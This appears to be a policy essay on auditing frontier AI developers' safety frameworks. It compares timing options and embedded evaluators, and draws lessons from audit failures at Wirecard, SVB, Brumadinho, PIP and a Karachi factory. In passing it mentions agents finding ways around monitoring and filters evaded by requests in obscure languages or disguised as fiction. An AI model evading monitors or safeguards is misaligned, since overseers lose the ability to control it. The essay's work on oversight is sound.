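**Interim reviews.** American listed companies must have an outside auditor review their quarterly accounts. The reviewer questions managers and looks for figures that look wrong, but does not do the testing that an annual audit involves. A reviewer of an AI developer could ask each quarter for a list of releases, changes to the framework and every use of an override. A manager determined to hide something could probably do so, but honest companies would learn of problems early. A control that failed in February would be repaired in April, while the logs still exist.

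When the period covered by a security audit report ends in September and a customer needs assurance until December, the audited company often writes a "bridge letter" (or "gap letter") stating that its controls have not materially changed. The company's management signs the letter, not the auditor, and it usually covers no more than three months. A frontier developer could rarely sign one truthfully, since a new model may well be a material change. It could instead publish a dated list of what has changed since the audit. The Illinois ban on misleading statements would apply to that list, which would give the developer some reason to keep it accurate.

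Reviews triggered by changes to a model track risk better than reviews on a fixed schedule, but someone has to define the trigger. Illinois already requires a new transparency report when a developer "substantially" modifies a model, so legislators could require a short auditor's review at the same time. However, the developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A company that wanted fewer reviews could raise the threshold or split one large change into several small ones.

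Under the federal bill, the Under Secretary of Commerce would write the criteria. The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is *deployed*, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Further training that made the model much more capable without changing the product around it might not count, so the Under Secretary should make clear that it does.

METR's work on Anthropic's February risk report is a small but good example of a triggered review. Because Anthropic was going to revise the report, METR published an updated review beside the original and listed the differences between the two. It also committed to publishing a third review if the final text changed in a way that affected its opinions. This took a lot of effort, since the reviews covered only one section of one document and appeared in May.

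**Checks before release.** An auditor could confirm, before each launch, that the company had met its own release conditions. Homewood and colleagues consider delaying certain actions until the company complies in key areas as one response to a review, and they recommend it in both of their more demanding packages. But a small audit team would be under pressure to approve a launch that the whole company was waiting for. Once its approval became a condition of release, it also could not credibly audit that condition at the end of the year, so another firm would have to. The check would also come too late for internal use, because staff may work with a model for months before customers see it.

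Finance offers a useful precedent for limiting how long audit evidence can be relied on. Before a company sells securities, its auditor can write to the banks handling the sale that nothing suggests certain figures have worsened since the last accounts. American standards allow this only within 135 days of the end of the last period that the auditor audited or reviewed. For the invented developer, the same limit would expire in mid-May, two weeks after the report came out.

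**Continuous monitoring.** A program could check daily whether every model answering outside requests is on the list of approvals, and alert the auditor to any that is not. This would cut the time to discover an unapproved release from months to a day, but it could not show whether the approving officer had read the results. The Illinois act provides only for an annual report, so the auditor also needs a way to report alerts during the year. The contract should let the auditor go to the board immediately, and publish if the board does nothing.

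### The half-yearly audit in the June draft

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the federal discussion draft of June 2026 would have had licensed IVOs check compliance and assess adequacy together twice a year, and whenever the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked. The duty would have lapsed after three years. It covered every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company that refused could have owed up to $1 million a day.

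Industry disliked the frequency of the audits and the access they required. Mollenkamp reports in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group that supported much of the draft, objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing that might expose trade secrets.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors made the compliance audit annual and kept the half-yearly check only as the adequacy assessment of very large developers. The IVO must report more often if it judges that the risks require it. After each assessment, the developer must send the government a summary that includes the IVO's determination of whether the developer followed its framework. The very largest companies therefore still get a half-yearly check on compliance, though a less visible one. A developer with $2 billion in annual revenue would go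 from two licensed audits a year to one unlicensed audit.

How much that matters depends on the pace of releases. If a half-yearly report came out two months after its period ended, the newest public information would be between two and eight months old, compared with four to 16 months for the annual report in the timeline. Just before the next one appeared, the half-yearly report would not cover four of the invented developer's models, compared with eight for the annual report. The second audit each year might cost another $1 million, though the auditor would already know the company. Homewood and colleagues propose a review every 12 months even in their most comprehensive package.

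A fixed calendar also doesn't adjust to events. It requires a full audit even after six quiet months, while the public may have to wait until August for one after a risky release in January. The FRONTIER Act has a better mechanism, but only for the adequacy work. An IVO that determines, because of new information or a changed model, that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid must report this within seven days. The developer has seven days to say what it will do, the IVO has seven more to judge the answer, and the government receives both within 21 days of the developer's getting the report. These deadlines apply only once the IVO makes its determination, so an IVO that reviews nothing between reports would never trigger them. Still, it would be useful for Congress to give the compliance auditor the same duty.

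### Evaluators inside the company

The most ambitious remedy is to embed outside evaluators in the companies. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would, among other things, verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, which is most of what a compliance auditor does. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same.

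During the negotiations, both companies sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets, Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 14 October METR proposed terms that included private interviews with staff and timely publication.

The next day Anthropic announced its arrangement. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the redacted text. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results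 of its risk assessments. Other partners get less: SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, still needs approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with the four organisations named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo can publish information it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but finds that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, because a four-month project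 on selected questions, though valuable research, isn't ongoing access and will leave most of 2027 uncovered unless OpenAI extends it.

Unlike annual auditors, embedded evaluators can see a model while the company is still training it and can learn of a changed safeguard on the day it changes. But they get their authority from the company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel is imperfect. The difference is large, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

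Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no power that Anthropic can't revoke. METR itself discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of the complaint, but not the point about revocation.

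Evaluators also depend on employees' willingness to talk. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

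An annual auditor should therefore treat an embedded team as a source of evidence. If METR kept a dated note of each release decision it witnessed, the auditor could compare the notes with the company's approval records, and the company would find it much harder to falsify those records undetected. The auditor could then give an opinion on the whole year without being permanently on site, and the embedded team would not have to give one.

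### Whether controls outlast models

Defenders of the annual audit can argue that the worry about new models is misplaced, because the auditor mainly tests the company's controls, which change more slowly than its models. A furniture maker counts its stock the same way each week even though the stock changes. If the block on unapproved releases worked for all six models in 2028 and the software has not changed, it will probably work for Model G.

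Approval procedures, record-keeping, reports to the board and an officer's power to stop a launch are controls that do not depend much on what the model can do. Readers can therefore learn something about the following year from an annual audit of these controls, provided the company discloses any changes to them.

If a control has to restrain the model itself, the fact that it hasn't changed is weak evidence that it will work on a new model. A filter that stopped 97 percent of dangerous requests to Model F may stop far fewer to Model G, which understands requests in obscure languages or disguised as fiction. Monitoring that caught one generation of agents may miss the next, even if its code is the same. Tests can also become less effective, because a method that elicited all of an old model's knowledge may elicit only half of a new one's.

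At the start of the engagement, the auditor should divide the controls into two lists. The auditor should fully test those that depend on people and paperwork once a year. Those that depend on the model's abilities (filters, monitoring, isolation during tests, and the tests themselves) should be retested whenever the developer releases a more capable model to customers or puts one into wide internal use. After each retest, the auditor should sign a two-page update to accompany the annual report. If each update took two people two weeks, six updates would cost the hypothetical developer about $144,000 a year, adding 14 percent to the cost of a $1 million audit. Readers could check for an update before relying on a new model, and if there were none, they would know that nobody outside the company had yet tested the model's safeguards.

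## Clean opinions and certificates that came before disasters

Retesting safeguards after each release keeps an audit opinion up to date. It doesn't help if the opinion was wrong when the auditor signed it, or was correct but didn't address the danger. Both have happened in older kinds of auditing. In each case below, an established firm gave a paying client a favourable report or certificate before a disaster.

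| Client and auditor | What the auditor vouched for | Last favourable report | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wirecard, a German payments company (EY) | Its annual accounts were fair | April 2019 | Filed for insolvency in June 2020 |
| Silicon Valley Bank, California (KPMG) | Its accounts were fair and its controls over financial reporting worked | 24 February 2023 | Regulators closed it on 10 March 2023 |
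| Vale's dam at Brumadinho, Brazil (TÜV SÜD) | The dam was stable | September 2018 | Collapsed on 25 January 2019, killing 270 people |
| PIP, a French maker of breast implants (TÜV Rheinland) | Its quality system met EU rules | Certificate in force until 2010 | French authorities found industrial silicone in the implants in 2010 |
| Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Pakistan (RINA) | Its working conditions met a standard called SA8000 | August 2012 | Burned on 11 September 2012, killing more than 250 people |

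Germany's audit regulator judged that EY did its work on Wirecard badly, and the allegations about the dam are more serious. The auditors of the bank and the implant maker can argue that they followed the rules, and that the rules required too little. Outsiders cannot tell whether the auditors or the rules were at fault in the factory's case.

### Wirecard and the Brumadinho dam

Wirecard processed card payments. It said that in countries where it had no licence, partner companies in Asia did the work and a trustee held the money due to Wirecard at a Singapore bank. An auditor normally checks a bank balance by asking the bank to confirm it directly. Martin Wambach, whom the German parliament appointed to go through the files of Wirecard's auditor, EY, found that in the 2018 audit EY seemed to have confirmed the revenue from these partners only indirectly, through letters from the partners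 and the trustee. In earlier audits, EY had relied on executives' verbal assurances for key questions, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*.

The problem was easy to find. Wirecard hired KPMG for a special audit in 2019, and Alexander Geschonneck, the partner in charge, later told a parliamentary hearing that there were no bank documents for 2016 to 2018. The NZ Herald quotes him as saying that what his team did "was not rocket science". According to Fortune (2020), the Singapore bank has said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee ever had such an account there.

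EY says it was the victim of an elaborate fraud. This defence has some force, because there were signs that somebody had faked bank confirmations, but forgery is much easier when the auditor accepts documents that come through the client. EY also knew the partner business well, having written a paper proposing how Wirecard should account for it. According to the text published by European Investors, the parliamentary committee concluded that EY could and should therefore have checked what was really going on. BNN Bloomberg reports that EY signed the 2016 accounts although its own audit had raised some 20 issues.

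In March 2023 Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new public-interest clients, such as listed companies. It fined five auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. Seven others gave up their licences, which ended the proceedings against them.

The dam at Brumadinho held back wet mining waste for Vale, a large iron ore producer. Engineers judge such a dam by its stability factor, roughly the ratio of its strength to the forces acting on it, and they want a margin above one. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, employees of the certifier, TÜV SÜD, saw that the dam did not reach the required factor, but they adopted a new and faulty method of calculation and declared it safe. If that is right, the certifier knew about the danger when it signed.

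The SEC (2022) sued Vale for misleading investors, alleging that the company had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates since 2016. According to the complaint, Vale removed auditors who refused to cooperate, and one auditor agreed to issue declarations in return for lucrative contracts. Vale resolved the case in March 2023 for $55.9 million, according to NYU's Securities Enforcement Empirical Database.

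Nearly eight years after the Brumadinho dam collapsed, the courts have yet to settle what TÜV SÜD owes. About 1,400 claimants are seeking some €600 million from the company in Munich, according to *Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May* (2026) by their lawyers, Pogust Goodhead, and the judges still have to hear technical experts. A criminal trial of Vale and TÜV SÜD employees opened in Brazil in February 2026, according to ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026). Until those cases end, the account of the changed calculation remains an allegation.

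### Silicon Valley Bank and the PIP implants

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology start-ups and put much of the money into government-backed bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. One large group, carried at $91.3 billion, was worth $76.2 billion by the end of the year. American accounting rules let a bank report bonds at roughly their cost if it intends and is able to hold them until they are repaid. The $15.1 billion loss would therefore matter only if the bank had to sell in a hurry. Ninety-four percent of its deposits were uninsured, and on 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion in a day.

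Silicon Valley Bank's accounts may well have been correct. Dan Goelzer, a former member of the American audit regulator, says in Bloomberg Government's *KPMG’s Work for Silicon Valley Bank Exposes Audit Limits* that "there are limits to what the auditor is responsible for." KPMG's American chief, Paul Knopp, makes the same point in City AM's *KPMG stands behind audit of Silicon Valley Bank* and adds that an auditor cannot know how markets and customers will behave after the report is out.

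But the audit did have to consider whether the bank could survive another year, a question close to the actual danger. *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), by the Democratic minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives the fullest account of how KPMG answered it. On 22 February the lead partner sent colleagues a newspaper article about investors betting against the bank because of its bond losses. On 23 February he approved a checklist of 64 conditions that might threaten a company's survival, with every one answered "no". He signed off the audit the next day. One of the conditions was a fall of more than 20 percent in the share price within a year, and the bank's market value had fallen from $44 billion to $17 billion.

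The Senate staff counted six conditions that KPMG should have ticked on its checklist. KPMG disputes five and calls the other a documentation error. Ticking all six would not have forced a warning, because the form lets an auditor explain why a condition is not a threat. KPMG could have pointed out that the bonds carried no risk of default and would repay in full, and that the bank's own regulators thought it unlikely to fail. Filling in the checklist honestly would probably have led to the same clean opinion, but a reviewer could have read KPMG's reasoning.

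KPMG charged $10.9 million for that audit and has faced no penalty for it. The Senate staff took no position on whether KPMG broke any standard, and Bloomberg Government's *Senate Report on SVB Fails to Recognize Accounting Illiteracy* (2025), an opinion piece, disputes their criticism. In August 2026 a federal judge let investors add a securities fraud claim against KPMG, based on about 300 new allegations drawn from KPMG's files, according to Kessler Topaz's *SVB Investor’s Securities Fraud Claims Against KPMG Given Green Light* (2026). The judge has not ruled on whether the allegations are true.

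PIP filled implants with industrial silicone instead of approved medical silicone, and more than 400,000 women in 68 countries received them, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). PIP needed an audit of its quality system to sell implants in the EU, and it appointed TÜV Rheinland to do it. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined an implant or the company's business records. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. According to Taylor Wessing (2017), she argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown what PIP was buying.

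Schmitt was probably right about the invoices, but TÜV had no general duty to look at them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a certifier did not have to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records unless it had evidence that something was wrong. It also held that the purpose of the certifier's work was to protect patients. A certifier could then do its duty without ever checking what was inside the product. EU law has since required at least one unannounced visit every five years.

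The judges left it to national law whether a careless certifier must compensate patients. German courts had found TÜV not liable. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013 whether or not PIP had deceived it. Another French court overturned a ruling against TÜV in 2015, and the French litigation continued for years afterward.

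### The Karachi factory

SA8000 is a private standard on working conditions, including health and safety and child labour. RINA, an Italian company, certified the Ali Enterprises factory to this standard three weeks before the fire, using a local subcontractor for the audit. In 2020 a Karachi court convicted two men of arson, which no inspector could have predicted. But survivors described locked exits and barred windows, which an inspector could have seen in one walk through the building.

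Either the inspectors missed the locked doors or the factory unlocked them for the visit. The audit report would help to settle this, but RINA has not published it. In 2018, campaign groups and survivors complained to the Italian government's contact point for multinational companies that the report was deficient and incorrect, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Complaint filed against Italian auditor for ignoring fatal flaws in garment factory*. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* reports that, after months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have paid the families.

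The officials closed the case in December 2020. Extracts from their final statement, published as the Italian National Contact Point's *Italy* (2020), recommend that RINA make "a humanitarian gesture without any implication in terms of liability". The officials did not publish the mediator's report, because RINA did not consent. Illinois's rule that developers must publish their audit reports would prevent at least this kind of secrecy.

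### How the same causes could arise at an AI developer

**Too narrow a scope.** KPMG reviewed 170 reports by Silicon Valley Bank's internal auditors, some of them about missing fraud policies and unreliable risk models, and recorded that none had a direct effect on financial reporting. It also knew that about 40 percent of the risk division's controls were failing their tests. An auditor of an AI developer could sort evidence the same way. Suppose engineers explaining how they approve releases mention that agents keep finding ways around the monitoring. If the developer has promised only "appropriate" monitoring in its framework, the auditor can record the remark and decide that it does not affect compliance.

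The auditor should first list the main ways the company's models could cause a catastrophe, and print next to the opinion any that the framework does not promise to control. The auditor's right to go to the board, and to publish if the board does nothing, should also cover serious dangers outside the audit's scope.

EY relied on weak evidence at Wirecard, accepting letters from companies and a trustee that Wirecard had chosen. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a file of test results that the evaluation team exported for the auditor, or an outside evaluator's letter that the developer forwarded. The auditor should get both from the source, and ask the evaluator directly which version it tested and when. If the developer rents its computers, the cloud company can confirm how much computing power it used each month, as a bank would confirm a balance. That would expose a training run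 missing from the list of models, but it would not work for developers that own their data centres.

Genuine documents are also weak evidence if the auditor can't interpret them. Signature Bank, another KPMG client that failed in March 2023, ran its own blockchain payment system. When Senate staff interviewed the KPMG auditor who had tested it, he could not describe the basic principles of cryptocurrency technology. An accountant reading transcripts of a test of whether an AI model can help build weapons could be in the same position, and would need a specialist's help.

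**Dependence on the client.** KPMG had audited Silicon Valley Bank for 28 years. When the bank's board considered inviting other firms to bid for the work, KPMG's chief operating officer turned up unexpectedly at a closed board meeting. Signature's chief risk officer was a former KPMG partner who had signed the bank's 2021 audit opinion three months before taking the post. None of this proves that anyone softened a finding, but the Gujarat experiment shows that auditors respond strongly to who pays them.

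Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares AI audits to bond ratings before 2008, as Caroline Siegel-Singh also does. Scholl adds that the buyer of a building usually wants a strict fire inspector, but some buyers of AI may prefer a lenient verifier because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. The bond-rating comparison fits well when developers choose among several verifiers. It fits less well when a verifier is drawn at random from a few qualified teams, though Scholl objects that a random draw removes the competition that was supposed to improve the methods.

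If a developer does replace its auditor, the new auditor should ask the old one why, as financial auditors must. Vale's replacement auditors could have learned a lot from such a conversation. The developer's contract with each auditor should therefore waive confidentiality for these conversations.

**Announced visits.** PIP always knew when TÜV was coming. Advance notice matters less at an AI developer, because most of the evidence is a year of logs recorded before the auditor arrives. It still matters for anything that leaves no record, such as whether staff share passwords to the servers that hold the model weights, or whether test environments are normally as isolated as they are on the day of the inspection. An auditor could make a few of these checks without notice each year, and choose that morning which engineers to interview. Developers may lawfully control access to their premises,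 so the contract has to allow unannounced visits.

KPMG's lead partner approved the checklist on whether the bank could stay in business one day before the opinion, although the firm says it considered the question throughout the audit. On 9 March, as the bank's share price collapsed, the team also signed a letter supporting an emergency share sale, using figures that were ten days old. The bank abandoned the sale before KPMG could issue the letter. An AI auditor would face similar time pressure if a launch or a share offering depended on its report. The safest course is to freeze the list of open questions a month before the signing date and have a partner from outside the team agree to the closing of each one. At Wirecard, that would have meant an outside partner reviewing each of EY's 20 issues.

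A reader on the outside could have seen some of these causes, but not all.

| Cause | What outsiders could see before the failure | What to look for in an AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Silicon Valley Bank's own annual report gave the market value of its bonds | The danger that people worry about most is missing from the criteria |
| Weak evidence | Newspapers reported that Wirecard was inventing business, and it answered that speculators were manipulating its shares | The report relies on interviews, summaries and management's statements |
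| Dependence | Decades with one auditor, and a former audit partner in a senior post at Signature | An unexplained change of auditor, or other contracts between the two companies |
| Announced visits | EU rules did not require surprise inspections | The developer knew the date of every test |
| Speed | Nothing | Few hours worked, or many issues closed in the last week, if the report gives them |

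Regulators can also discount public warnings. While the press was questioning Wirecard's accounts, German regulators banned investors from betting against its shares, and the ban made the company's story more believable (Insurance Journal, *EY and Germany’s Finance Minister Blamed for Oversight Failings in Wirecard Collapse*, 2021).

### How often auditors miss problems, and how often they warn

These five cases are well known because they ended badly. Parliaments don't investigate clean opinions that turn out to be right, so the cases can't show how often audits fail or whether the signs in the table predict failure. Nearly every company pays its own auditor, and many have kept the same one for decades without collapsing. The Senate staff studied KPMG's audits of three banks that had failed. If KPMG's teams also answered "no" 64 times for banks that are still open, those answers are evidence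 of careless paperwork but don't help predict which banks will fail.

The most useful figures come from American company accounts. In the study of 127 frauds that the GAO cited, auditors had reported a material weakness beforehand in 28 percent of cases. Research on bankruptcies has generally found that about half of the companies that fail received no warning about their survival in their last audit report. It has also generally found that most companies that receive such a warning are still in business a year later.

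Suppose 50 of 10,000 companies are committing a serious fraud. Auditors report a material weakness at 28 percent of those 50, which is 14, and at 5 percent of the 9,950 honest companies, which is about 498. (The 50 and the 5 percent are assumptions.) An investor should put the chance of fraud at any one company at 0.5 percent before reading its report, 2.7 percent (14 in 512) after a warning, and just under 0.4 percent (36 in 9,488) after a clean report. The warning is useful even though it is usually a false alarm. The clean report barely changes the odds, and most clean reports are right mainly because most companies are honest.

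The selection also works in the other direction, because successful audits are often invisible. If a company corrects its figures before the auditor signs, it gets a clean opinion and nobody hears of the error. The auditors whom Vale removed for refusing to cooperate had done their job, but the public saw only the declaration somebody else signed. Even EY eventually stopped the fraud at Wirecard. In June 2020, according to BTW Media, it could not get enough evidence for €1.9 billion in the trust accounts. Wirecard filed for bankruptcy three days after admitting that the money probably did not exist, according to Compliance Week's *EY Germany receives two-year ban over Wirecard audit work*. A proper check several years earlier would have had the same effect.

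Comparable figures for frontier AI won't exist for a long time. Auditing five developers every year for five years would produce 25 reports. If no catastrophe followed any of them, the sampling formula would rule out only failure rates above 11 percent per report, and 11 percent is far too high to be reassuring. Researchers could learn more quickly by counting smaller failures, such as skipped tests or disabled monitors, that come to light after an auditor has given a clean opinion on the year they happened.

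## Overseeing the auditors and checking that audits change anything

Some regulators already count such failures by reading auditors' files after the audit. The PCAOB, which writes the American standards for auditing internal controls, also inspects the firms that audit listed companies. It inspects firms with more than 100 of these clients every year and most others at least once every three years.

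### How the PCAOB inspects an audit

Inspectors choose which audits to inspect, some at random but most because they look risky, and the firm has no say. According to PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, they read the working papers on a few difficult areas and interview the audit team. If they suspect a fault, they discuss it with the firm and then put it in writing, and the firm can reply. The fault goes into Part I.A of the public report if the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. The "deficiency rate" is the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A fault.

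A deficiency in an audit does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors often can't tell whether they were, because they see only what the auditor kept and what the company published. Relying on the auditor's records would be a serious obstacle to inspecting AI audits in Illinois, where a developer may forbid its auditor to copy or remove materials. Legislators who want inspections must first decide who keeps the evidence.

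The PCAOB also criticises firms' quality-control systems, but it keeps those criticisms private if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. This gives firms a good reason to fix problems, but it hides information that clients would badly want when choosing an auditor.

The table gives deficiency rates by year of inspection. The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
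|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms | – | – | – | 34% | 26% | 13% |
| All inspected firms | – | – | – | 46% | 38% | 23% |

The 2020 to 2022 figures come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), the 2023 figures from the PCAOB, and the rest from Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026). Because inspectors favour risky audits, the rates probably overstate how bad the average audit is.

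Smaller firms do much worse than the Big Four in audit inspections. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 10 of 29 BDO audits in 2025. The rate for foreign firms outside the international networks was 58 percent. An AI audit firm with 20 staff and two clients would be more like these firms than like Deloitte, so a regulator should expect gaps in its first audit files.

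### Whether the 2025 figures can be trusted

EY's deficiency rate in PCAOB inspections fell from 28 percent to 5 percent in one year, which the firm attributes to $1 billion of spending on technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that the Big Four's overall decline was random. If earlier trends had continued, their combined 2025 rate would have been 14 to 17 percent, not 8 percent. The article suggests, while acknowledging that this is speculation, that the PCAOB's board or the SEC may have removed findings that the inspectors proposed. Its evidence is circumstantial, mainly that the board dated the four firms' reports up to nine weeks apart, although it had dated all four on the same day the year before.

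Results from abroad are inconclusive. The rate for foreign members of the international networks rose slightly, from 24 to 26 percent. If inspectors had become more lenient in general, that rate would probably have fallen too, but leniency toward only the big American firms would have produced this pattern.

The suspicion has taken hold because the PCAOB has had a difficult two years. In 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it, and it survived only because the Senate changed the bill. The SEC, which supervises the PCAOB, has since replaced all but one of its board members. Accounting Today's *SEC OKs slimmer budget and salaries for PCAOB* reports that the SEC also approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million, a 9.4 percent cut. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) reports that the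 board completed 28 auditing cases in 2025 before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and five in the rest of the year.

The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audits and more on firms' systems of quality control. Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that the SEC approved changes to the underlying rule on 2 November. In Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, Logothetis says inspectors would evaluate whether a firm's governance, culture and monitoring consistently produce good audits. This makes some sense, because a bad system will keep producing bad audits after the firm corrects one file. But an inspector who mostly reads a firm's quality manual will learn less about whether its staff follow it.

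### Four ways to oversee AI auditors

The PCAOB has no authority over audits of safety frameworks, so AI auditors would need their own overseer. The table shows which of four tools each American law or bill contains.

| | Registration | Licence | Repeating some audits | Liability to people who relied on the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | No | No | No | Left to general law |
| California's AB 1405 and SB 813 | Compulsory from 2029 | Voluntary designation | No, but auditors must keep documents for ten years | Left to general law |
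| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | No | No | No | Left to general law |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | No separate register | Yes | The Under Secretary may order it | Only for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct |

Registration shows the state which auditors are in the market but little about their quality. According to CAalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026), 863 of the 1,444 firms registered with the PCAOB do none of the audits it oversees.

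Licensing lets the state refuse or remove bad auditors, if it is willing to. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined only $745,000, and that governments have deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left. The problem would be worse in AI. If only three teams were qualified, revoking one licence would remove a third of the market, and everybody would know the regulator was reluctant to do it. A temporary ban on new clients, like the one Germany imposed on EY, is a more believable threat.

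Repeating a sample of audits is the most direct check on auditors. With five audits a year, a second team could redo one for about $1 million, and every auditor would know that its work might be repeated. In Jefferson Public Radio's report, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the FAS suggests a cheaper version, in which evaluators share their results so that others can judge their quality. Developers' restrictions on evidence limit both versions.

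Auditors' **liability** is weakest toward the victims of a catastrophe, where it would matter most. Under the Illinois Public Accounting Act, a careless accountant is generally liable to someone other than the client only if the accountant knew that a primary aim of the client was to benefit or influence that particular person. A stranger hurt in a catastrophe would be very unlikely to meet that test. American courts have sometimes let injured workers sue careless safety inspectors, so an evaluator without an accounting licence might face more legal risk than an accountant who did the same work. Courts have limited auditors' liability since the 1930s for fear of ruinous claims from an unlimited number of people, and claims after an AI catastrophe could be the largest yet. A fixed cap on liability, perhaps ten times the audit fee, would keep auditors insurable and still make carelessness expensive.

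The companies that joined the White House accord face even less oversight, because they choose an auditor who needs no licence. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees this as a strength because it avoids the usual faults of government licensing. It expects the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that broke its public promise. But it points out that the accord does not define "robust" controls or name any sanction, so a developer cannot know whether a clean audit would protect it.

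### Michael Power's argument

All four tools rest on the assumption that a well-supervised audit does some good. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, questioned that assumption in *The Audit Society* (1997). He wanted to explain why British governments in the 1980s and 1990s had extended auditing to hospitals, universities, schools and charities with little evidence that it improved any of them.

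His answer begins with the comfort that audits provide. Officials had given up much of their direct control over public services but still had to assure voters that somebody was watching, and audits let them do so from a distance. An audit's quality is hard to observe, so people judge it by whether a respectable person followed a respectable procedure. For the same reason, a scandal seldom discredits auditing itself, and critics instead blame the auditor in charge and demand stricter audits.

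An auditor can check only what leaves a trace, so an organisation has to change how it works before the auditor arrives. It has to write down its objectives, define measures and keep records, which Power calls making things auditable. For example, a university department that had relied on professors' judgement of each other's teaching now needs forms showing that they made those judgements.

Auditors also usually can't judge the work itself, whether it is surgery, teaching or research. Instead, they check the system that is supposed to guarantee its quality. Power calls this the control of control. A hospital can then pass because it has a procedure for reviewing operations, even if no surgeon operates differently as a result. Logothetis's plan for the PCAOB moves in the same direction, from checking the audit to checking the firm's system for producing audits.

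Power thought an audit could go wrong in two opposite ways. In **decoupling**, the organisation sets up an office to satisfy the auditor by writing policies, answering questions and filing evidence, while everybody else works as before. In **colonisation**, the audit's values replace the organisation's own. For example, if auditors count publications, academics write more and shorter papers and choose safe topics, so the count rises while the organisation gets worse at its purpose.

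Power wanted to keep checks, but in an earlier pamphlet, *The Audit Explosion* (1994), he preferred ones that were closer to the work, more qualitative and more dependent on conversation among people who understood it. His case rests mostly on examples and reasoning, with little measurement, so his claims are best treated as predictions that still need testing.

### What readers think an opinion means

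Audits can do harm if they give people misplaced comfort. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what it thinks it gets. In a study published in 1993, Brenda Porter surveyed auditors, company officials and the public in New Zealand. She attributed 50 percent of the gap to standards that did not require what people could reasonably expect, 34 percent to unreasonable expectations and 16 percent to auditors who fell short of the standards.

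An Illinois audit could have all three faults. A reader who takes "substantially complied" to mean that a developer's models can't cause a catastrophe expects too much. It is reasonable to assume that the auditor checked whether the company reported its safety incidents, but the act leaves that duty out of the section that auditors review. An auditor who claims to have examined every release but missed a private preview has fallen short.

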